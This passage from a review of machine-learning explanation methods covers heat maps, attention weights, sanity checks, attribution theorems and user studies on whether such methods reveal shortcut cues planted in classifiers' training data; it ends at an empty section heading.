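The simplest method worked best for BERT but usually found only one word of an ordered pair in the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the numbers that represent each word reversed this pattern. A method that works on one model may therefore not work on another, and a method that finds single words may miss pairs.

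Precision also depended on the methods' settings. For BERT, the integrated gradients figures in the table use a baseline that replaces each word with a special "mask" symbol. Precision on the single word fell from 0.71 to 0.29 when the baseline was a zero vector, which the method's inventors recommended for text. The gradient for a word is a list of numbers, and averaging them instead of measuring the list's overall magnitude lowered precision from 0.99 to about 0.4.

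These results come from one training run per model and from English texts with two possible labels. The planted words were new to the data and predicted the label perfectly, so they may have been easier to find than a habit that predicts the label correctly 60% of the time. Bastings and colleagues deliberately left out shortcuts such as word overlap, which highlighting individual words would not make clear to a person.

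### The dispute over attention

Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight when combining information from a text. In the simplest form of attention, the model computes a summary *h* = Σ *αₜhₜ*, where *hₜ* represents the word at position *t* and the weights *αₜ* add up to 1. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and treated the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a prediction.

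Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged this practice with two tests. First, they compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, scoring agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical ranking). Attention and gradients agreed at 0.37 for an LSTM trained on film reviews, and at about 0.1 for one that sorted messages about baseball and hockey.

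Second, they changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found very different weights, emphasising words such as "was", that gave almost exactly the same prediction. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same answer, the original set cannot show which word was responsible.

This can happen because an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words into each position before attention combines the positions. If two positions carry nearly the same evidence, with values of 0.80 and 0.78, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.798, and reversing the weights gives 0.782. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement between attention and gradients in a simpler model without this mixing, at about 0.65 for film reviews.

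Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test but objected to the second. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights separately for each text does not create another model that would produce the new ones. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

Their own experiments showed that some of the datasets were unsuitable for settling the question. When they forced a model to give every word equal weight, its score on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention hardly mattered there, so changing it could not reveal much.

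They then used the LSTM's attention weights to guide a simpler model that looked at each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored only 0.700 with alternative weights, which the researchers had trained to differ from the originals while producing similar predictions. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. On medical records of anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

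The two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. Attention weights can carry information about how important words are, but a large weight on a word does not establish that the prediction depends on it. A developer who suspects a shortcut can test for it more directly by removing or replacing the word. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that most earlier studies examined models that classify text rather than generate it.

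### Multiple-choice tests and preference data

Developers often evaluate current language models with multiple-choice questions, which can also contain artefacts. The correct option might be longer or more carefully worded than the others. The test equivalent to hiding the premise is to show a model the options without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines legal benchmarks for this weakness, and *BenchMarker* (2026) offers a toolkit that draws on methods from education to find flaws in multiple-choice tests.

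When these models score well without seeing the question, the result is harder to interpret than it was for the classifiers of 2018. A model might be using an artefact, but it might also recognise which option is true, work out what the question probably was, or remember the test from its training data. Contrasting examples help separate these possibilities. If a small change to the question makes a different option correct, a model that relies only on the options will keep giving its old answer.

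Similar artefacts could arise in preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers train a model to predict their choices. If raters tended to choose longer answers, the model could score well by favouring length, even when a short answer was better. Hiding the user's request from the model would show how well it could predict the choices from the answers alone. Some of that success would be legitimate, because a clear answer can be recognised without the request. Comparing answers of similar quality but different lengths would test for the length shortcut more directly.

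## Do explanations describe the model truthfully?

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in film reviews, so they knew which words a correct explanation had to highlight. Researchers don't have this knowledge for an ordinary model, so they judge explanations by indirect tests. They have found serious faults in popular methods this way, but each test can also give a bad explanation a high score or a good one a low score.

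### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. It can be either without the other. If the snow classifier labels a photograph "wolf", a heat map that highlights the animal's muzzle is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier ignores the animal. A map that highlights the snow is faithful, but a reader who trusts the classifier might blame the explanation method for the odd result. People searching for shortcuts most need faithful explanations in cases like this, where the explanation seems implausible.

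People cannot tell whether a heat map describes the model truthfully just by looking at it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector has no access to the model, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. It also marked the outlines of objects, which a reader would expect a good classifier to rely on.

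### Replacing the model's weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model has learned something else, and they proposed two tests of this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new saliency maps with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so a map that still looked like a good explanation could not be describing a real link between pictures and labels.

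They ran the tests on Inception and on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing. The table summarises the results for random weights. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

| Method | What happened to the map |
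|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Stayed almost the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed almost the same |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Positive and negative scores were scrambled, but the object's outline remained |

The result in the last row is mixed because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value or by its difference from a baseline, which is usually black. The black background of a handwritten digit therefore scores zero whatever the gradient is, and the white digit stays visible even when the gradients are random. A reader who looks only at the outline could mistake a map from an untrained network for a sensible explanation.

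Passing the test does not make a method faithful. A program that drew random dots would also produce a different map for every network.

### Objections to the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the choice of pictures had biased the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. The correct maps for the trained and untrained networks would then look alike, and a faithful method would fail the test.

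Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps for trained and untrained networks had to differ. In one, each picture combined a photograph from one group of categories, such as espresso, with a photograph from another, such as a baboon, and only the first determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same, so on these tasks the test gave no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but consider this requirement too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

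Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how the test measures change. One common measure of the similarity between two maps, the structural similarity index, includes this factor:

(2*σ*₁₂ + *C*) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + *C*)

Here *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, *σ*₁₂ is their covariance and *C* is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is also close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in this test. The test therefore favours noisy maps, and plain gradients in deep networks are often noisy.

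Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should show the lake as irrelevant whether the upper layers' weights are trained or random. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past the randomised layer. Randomising that layer barely changes their outputs, so a faithful explanation should barely change either.

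Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat gradient-based methods in tests that hid parts of the picture. Binder and several co-authors helped to develop relevance propagation, so they had an interest in defending it, but their mathematical argument about noise holds regardless. Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image model designed to make its maps readable. The test remains useful for catching a method that ignores the model, but ranking methods by their scores on it means little.

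### Hiding the highlighted parts

A deletion test hides the parts of an input in order of their explanation scores, highest first, and records how quickly the model's output falls. In the earlier photograph of a wolf in snow, hiding the snow first lowers the "wolf" score from 0.90 to 0.20, while hiding the animal first lowers it only to 0.70. The faster drop correctly identifies the explanation that ranks the snow first as the better one.

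A picture with holes in it is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may fall because the holes themselves disrupt the model, even if the hidden part played no role in the original prediction. Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by blurring each region instead, but blurring would hide the lettering of a copyright tag much better than it would hide a patch of snow.

Another test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-scored parts from all the pictures and trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model is trained on pictures with holes, it should not make errors just because the holes are unfamiliar. If its accuracy is still much lower than the original model's, the deleted parts contained information needed for the task.

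But retraining tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a tag, in a dataset where every horse also stands beside a hurdle. A faithful explanation highlights the tag. Once the tag is deleted, a new classifier can learn to use the hurdle and score just as well, so the faithful explanation appears to have picked an unimportant feature. The new classifier can also use the shape of the deleted area, since a horse-shaped hole is good evidence that the picture contained a horse.

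Many such measures now exist, and they often disagree about which methods are best. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note that developers can therefore make their own method look especially faithful by choosing a favourable measure. They also point out that some attribution methods, including Shapley values, rely on hiding features to compute their scores, so a test that hides features can repeat a method's mistakes instead of revealing them.

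### When methods disagree

A developer with no reliable test can compare the answers of different methods, but these often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if the most important features differed, or if these had a different order or opposite signs. They did not mind differences in the size of the scores, because methods use different scales.

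The researchers turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both. If one explanation ranks snow, sky and muzzle in that order, and another ranks snow, muzzle and ears, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

They then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a collection of photographs. For a network that classified the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For a network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement on these data was higher, but the table has only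 seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists would have an average agreement of about 0.71.

For photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions and ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

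Some of this disagreement is legitimate. On the tables of personal data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, while the second estimates how much a feature contributed compared with a baseline. These quantities differ where the output has levelled off. Both explanations could be faithful, but they will seem contradictory to a user who doesn't know what each method measures.

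Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, and 32% were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, so it would tend to hide a shortcut that nobody expects. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their everyday work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper reports that 86% had no principled approach, but this figure seems to come from 12 of these 14 answers, so it is only a rough guide.

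One response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a network both to be accurate and to make explanation methods agree about it. This spares users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can still make the same mistake.

### A mathematical limit on attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some questions about a model cannot be answered reliably from its attribution scores. Their result covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

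- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

A developer looking for shortcuts asks how the output responds when one feature changes within some range around the input. For example, would the output change if a watermark were slightly darker?

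The scores can fail to answer this question even when a model has only one feature. Suppose three models each compute a "wolf" score from snow depth alone. The photograph has 10 cm of snow and the baseline has none. Completeness then requires each model's attribution score for snow depth to equal its output at 10 cm minus its output at 0 cm.

| Snow depth | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
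| 0 cm (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 9 cm | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 cm (photograph) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 cm | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Attribution score for snow | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Models A and B have the same attribution score, even though only B responds to snow. Model C has a positive score, although a little more snow would lower its output. The scores depend on how each model behaves at the distant baseline, which need not be related to how it behaves near the photograph.

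The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user looks at the attribution scores and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "responds to snow" and "ignores snow". Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly recognising a model that responds, and specificity the chance of correctly recognising one that does not, each measured on the model where the user does worst. Then:

Sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

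Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering "responds" gives 1 and 0, so both strategies already reach the limit.

The result holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range in question. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a wide choice of behaviours elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

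The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't establish that SHAP is wrong about any particular network. Training might produce networks whose behaviour near an input usually resembles their behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tables of data and three collections of small images. They used each method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weak evidence about whether a map can locate something as large as a copyright tag.

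Several things remain possible. Attribution works for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, a developer can alter the feature many times and run the model on each version. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate *L*, then *n* random trials over a range of width *δ* detect an effect of size *ε* with probability:

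1 − (1 − 2*ε*/*Lδ*)ⁿ

If *L* is 1, the range is 0.05 and the effect is 0.01, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time and never give a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would give a sensitivity of over 90%. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided most of this work with the horse tag because they could use the heat map to choose one particular edit to try.

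*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose snow and pine trees almost always appear together. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones, so a ranking that is faithful to each network can change when the developer retrains. Treating the two features as tied could keep the ranking stable, but it would no longer be complete, because it would not order all the features.

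### A highlighted feature that is not a shortcut

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead someone who is looking for shortcuts. Haufe and colleagues show this with an example in which a model needs a feature that is unrelated to the answer. In an equivalent version, the label is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky, and the model receives two inputs. The first is the label plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone. The first input might be a camera's measurement of the animal's coat, distorted by the brightness of the day, and the second might be a light meter's reading of that brightness.

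| Picture | Label | Input 1: label + noise | Input 2: noise | Input 1 − input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, bright day | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wolf, dull day | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Husky, bright day | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Husky, dull day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The light meter alone is useless for telling the animals apart, because bright days are equally common for both. The camera alone is right at best 75% of the time, because a reading of 1 could mean either animal. A model that subtracts the light meter's reading from the camera's is always right.

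The model's gradient is 1 for the camera and −1 for the light meter, so the two inputs appear equally important. For the wolf on a bright day, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the camera a score of 2 and the light meter a score of −1. These scores are faithful, because the model does use the light meter. But a developer who mistook the light meter for a shortcut and removed it would reduce the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%. Deletion and retraining tests would confirm that the light meter matters, but not show why.

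Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. It can receive a large weight even when the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. If the noise has correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the best linear model gives the second input −*cs*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the first. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, this ratio is about −1.01, so the unrelated input gets slightly more weight than the informative one.

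Haufe and colleagues list gradients, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors. Inherently interpretable models have the same problem. Anyone can read the weight of −1 in the example, but they cannot tell from it alone whether the light meter predicts the label or only cleans up the camera's reading. Similarly, a disease might be linked to blood pressure but not to age, and a model might still need the patient's age because normal blood pressure changes as people get older. A hiring model might also give weight to an applicant's sex to correct another measurement that sex influences, so that weight would not by itself prove discrimination.

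It is unclear how often this happens. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to dismiss suppressors in artificial data built to contain them, but noted that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

The example also shows a limit to what an edited input can prove. Changing only the light meter's reading changes the model's output, just as pasting in the horse tag did. But when the day really is brighter, both readings rise and the output stays the same. An edit therefore shows that the output depends on a feature, and the developer still has to check whether that feature is associated with the label in the training data, as the horse tag was and the light meter's reading is not.

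### Proposals for a formal standard

Despite these criticisms, attribution heat maps can contain real information about a shortcut, though often in a form that people do not notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained a program to tell from a heat map whether a network relied on a planted cue. When the cue was a small square in the corner of simple artificial images, the program was right about 80% of the time on networks it had not seen before. Whoever builds a model can manipulate its explanations, so an outsider needs stronger assurance than a developer checking their own work.

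Researchers tend to invent a method and then look for uses for it. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues propose reversing this order. Researchers would first ask what a particular group of users needs to know, state that need as a mathematical problem, and design a method to solve it. They would then analyse the method in theory and test it on data where the right answer is known, and only after that work on other qualities, such as stability.

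They offer one such requirement, the statistical association property, which a method has if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the label. A method called Pattern meets the requirement in the light-meter example by measuring how each input varies with the model's output. The camera's reading tends to rise with the output, but the light meter's reading is unrelated to it and scores zero. The researchers also cite extensions of Pattern to additive models and to explaining single predictions made by non-linear models.

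This standard suits someone who wants to know which features predict the label. It would be wrong for an engineer who wants to delete inputs the model does not need, because Pattern gives the light meter a score of zero even though the model fails without it. Haufe and colleagues accept this and argue that no single explanation can answer every question. They describe the association property as necessary for many purposes but not sufficient. A snow detector's explanation could have this property even though the association between snow and wolves in the training pictures is spurious.

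Formal methods can make the reasoning very secure. *The Attribution Impossibility* checks its proof with Lean, a programming language that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. But a computer can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Haufe and colleagues note that it is hard to prove that a formal definition captures what users meant, so they recommend that specialists from several fields agree on the definition.

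## Can people spot a shortcut they do not already suspect?

Developers who suspect a particular cue can look for it on a heat map, or edit it out of a picture and see whether the model's output changes. Without a suspicion to test, they have to notice from the explanations that something is wrong with a model that seems to work, and even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't help if they miss the fault. Results from the few experiments that tested people on this task range from clear success with words in newsgroup messages to very limited success with cues planted in photographs.

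### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The most encouraging results came early, from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues used their two classifiers for messages about atheism and Christianity. The original did better on held-out messages, but the cleaned version, trained after many words such as "Posting" and "Host" were removed, did better on web pages. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would choose the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

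The researchers asked crowd workers, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for at most six messages and with at most six words per explanation. The test had four versions, with 100 people each. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four, and they did better with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes.

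The choice of messages also mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure called submodular pick to choose them. It gives each word an importance equal to the square root of the sum of its absolute scores across all messages. It then picks messages one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "Host" 2 and "God" 1. A message explained by "Posting" and "Host" adds 5. A second message explained by the same two words adds nothing, so the procedure would prefer one whose explanation includes "God".

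People chose the better classifier much more often with these messages than with random ones. But the procedure gives more weight to common cues. If a word has the same score wherever it appears, a word in 1% of messages gets a tenth of the importance of a word in all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues left the equivalent procedure for photographs to future work.

In a second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explained messages and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained a separate classifier for each person, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this once more to produce 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the outside web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and, when submodular pick chose the messages, removed about 200 words.

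These workers found a shortcut that nobody had described to them, but the task made the shortcut easier to spot. Anyone who knows what atheism is can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with it. Both experiments also implied that something was wrong by asking people to choose between two classifiers or to mark words for deletion.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that neither experiment had a comparison group without explanations. An earlier study by Groce and colleagues partly substitutes for one. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, its participants failed to notice the serious problems in the newsgroup data even after looking at many mistakes.

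Ribeiro and colleagues also ran tests with simulated users. In one, they added ten meaningless features that helped to predict the label in the training data but not in the final test. A program acting as the user marked every meaningless feature that appeared in the explanations as untrustworthy, then chose between two classifiers. The result shows that the explanations contained useful information, but the test assumes that the user can always recognise a bad feature.

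### Planting a tag, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations without that assumption. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. To recreate this, they planted a tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of a single category. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog.

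The researchers first confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut. They took pictures that the model had placed in other categories, added the cue, and measured how often the prediction switched to the cue's category:

Reliance = *P*(predicts the cue's category with the cue added | predicted another category before)

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays changes 180 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model contaminated if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.10 for all three.

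They then compared the models' heat maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Three measures covered different situations:

- *Known signal* compares the contaminated model's map of a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
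- *Cause for concern* compares the two models' maps of a picture without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing on the map would alert the engineer.
- *False alarm* compares the two models' maps of a picture with the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal model also appears to rely on the cue.

The table shows the results for bone age.

| Method | Known signal, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
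|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted the tag reasonably well, but none reliably showed the blur. Guided backpropagation showed the tag most clearly but was also the most likely to produce a false alarm. For dog breeds, the normal model's plain gradient matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better (0.76) than the contaminated model's did (0.71), so seeing the tag highlighted on such a map was not enough to conclude that the model relied on it.

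The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the two models' maps differed even on pictures without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown cue. Their conclusion is plausible, because a map can differ without looking suspicious, but the similarity index does not measure what a person would notice. Two normal networks might also produce maps that differ this much.

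Concept tests (TCAV) detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the contaminated and normal models gave similar results. A method that automatically finds concepts by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

Influence functions ranked more training pictures containing the cue near the top when the model was contaminated, but an engineer could notice this only by starting from a picture that contained the cue. A common check on such rankings is the share of top examples that belong to the right category. This share rose when the model was contaminated, so the check could make a faulty model look more trustworthy.

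### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions, and the rest also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

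| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Contaminated model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Contaminated model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered their median rating of the contaminated model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. They became less willing to recommend the model but did not reject it. People who saw influential examples also gave the normal model a 3, which suggests that they had become more doubtful in general rather than detected the fault. People who saw heat maps or concept tests still gave the normal model a 4, so these explanations may have helped somewhat even without a warning.

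Only people who had both a warning and concept tests gave the contaminated model a rating of 2. A concept test scores a named property, whereas someone viewing a heat map has to work out what the highlighted area means.

Small differences between these medians may not mean that participants noticed the planted cue. Warned participants who saw no explanations rated the contaminated model higher than the normal one, so a one-point gap can appear even when people have not detected the fault. In addition, the ratings measure willingness to use the model, so someone could choose 3 without having noticed the cue.

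### A program that reads the explanations

Cardozo and colleagues replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. They tested the earlier similarity measures on made-up heat maps and found that the measures hardly separated a perfect explanation from a useless one. An ideal map, which highlighted a planted stripe only when the model relied on it, scored 1.000 on the "known signal" measure, and a map of random noise scored 0.965. On the "cause for concern" measure, the ideal map scored 0.991 and the noise scored 0.996.

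Their alternative, the explainer divergence score, is the accuracy of a program that classifies explanations by whether they came from a contaminated model. Random guessing gives 50%. The made-up ideal maps scored 82.3% and the noise scored 51.2%.

For each planted cue, the researchers trained 100 contaminated and 100 normal networks to classify simple shapes. They trained the program on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 60. The table shows the program's accuracy for two cues, a small square in the corner and faint noise over the whole picture.

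| Explanation | Flat shapes, square | Flat shapes, noise | 3D shapes, square | 3D shapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 71.7% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Influential examples | 88.7% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 56.9% |

For the 3D shapes, heat maps revealed the contaminated model even when the image had no square and came from a category unrelated to the square. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would have shown a person that the model was contaminated.

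This does not contradict the study with 200 people, because the program had learned from thousands of explanations labelled as contaminated or normal, all involving the same cue that it later had to detect. The people had no such examples, and neither does an engineer with one unfamiliar model. The result is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, at least for simple artificial pictures. To search for unknown shortcuts, the program would need to recognise cues that were missing from its training.

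### Why some shortcuts are easier to notice

A cue is easiest to notice if it occupies a definite place and clearly does not belong there. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) created a cue that was in plain view but very hard to notice. It gave reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using these words. Yet they received 8.6% of the model's attention weights, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. A reader looking for heavily weighted words would probably have missed them.

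Heat maps can also direct people towards cues found in a particular part of an image. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs from PASCAL VOC, the benchmark with the horse tags. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar pictures with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw heat maps of those pictures.

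The heat maps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1% to 60.7%, a small gain that was only just statistically significant. They had a larger effect on what people thought the network was using. Of the features named by people with heat maps, 83.9% were ones that a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, compared with 54.6% for people without them. For horses, people with heat maps mentioned the background and colour less often. Nobody had established how much this network relied on either, so their answers may have been more accurate. But if a model did rely on brightness or blur, the same effect would make people less likely to notice the fault.

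Whether people spot a shortcut also depends on what they expect. In the husky study, 12 of the 27 students named snow before they saw any explanation, but the pictures they saw included two revealing mistakes. An engineer might not think to look for such mistakes. According to Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps can confirm that a classifier uses a visible cue only if the user examines pictures that contain the cue and asks for an explanation of the category that the cue predicts.

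Spotting a shortcut also requires knowledge of the subject. The crowd workers could judge whether a word had anything to do with religion, but they would have had more trouble with an X-ray, where an odd bright patch might be a sign of disease. Training in machine learning does not provide this knowledge, and doctors, who have it, are not trained to expect shortcuts.

### Recognising a wrong prediction

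Two larger studies tested whether explanations help people tell when a prediction is wrong. This is a different task from finding a shortcut, because a shortcut usually produces right answers during testing. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 members of the public a photograph, the model's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map or the three most similar training pictures from the predicted category.

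| Extra information | Everyday and natural objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was no more useful than a heat map that marked the most noticeable object without using any information about the classifier. Seeing similar training pictures helped people with ImageNet's varied objects but made them worse at judging dog breeds, perhaps because different breeds can look alike. The test pictures included many mistakes and some deliberately altered images, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

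Nguyen and colleagues also found that three common automatic scores for heat maps poorly predicted how well people performed with the maps. On all three, a map scores higher for overlapping a box drawn around the object. A faithful map of the snow classifier would therefore score lower for highlighting the snow, even though someone searching for a shortcut needs to see it.

*HIVE* (2021) reports studies of four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and two kinds of prototype network, with nearly 1,000 participants. Explanations increased people's trust even in wrong predictions and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

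*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and that it showed the prototypes for each category separately, without the model's scores for them. The second objection concerns the prototype networks, so it gives no reason to doubt the Grad-CAM result. People who trust a wrong answer because it comes with an explanation seem unlikely to question an answer that is correct.

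### Letting software propose the cue

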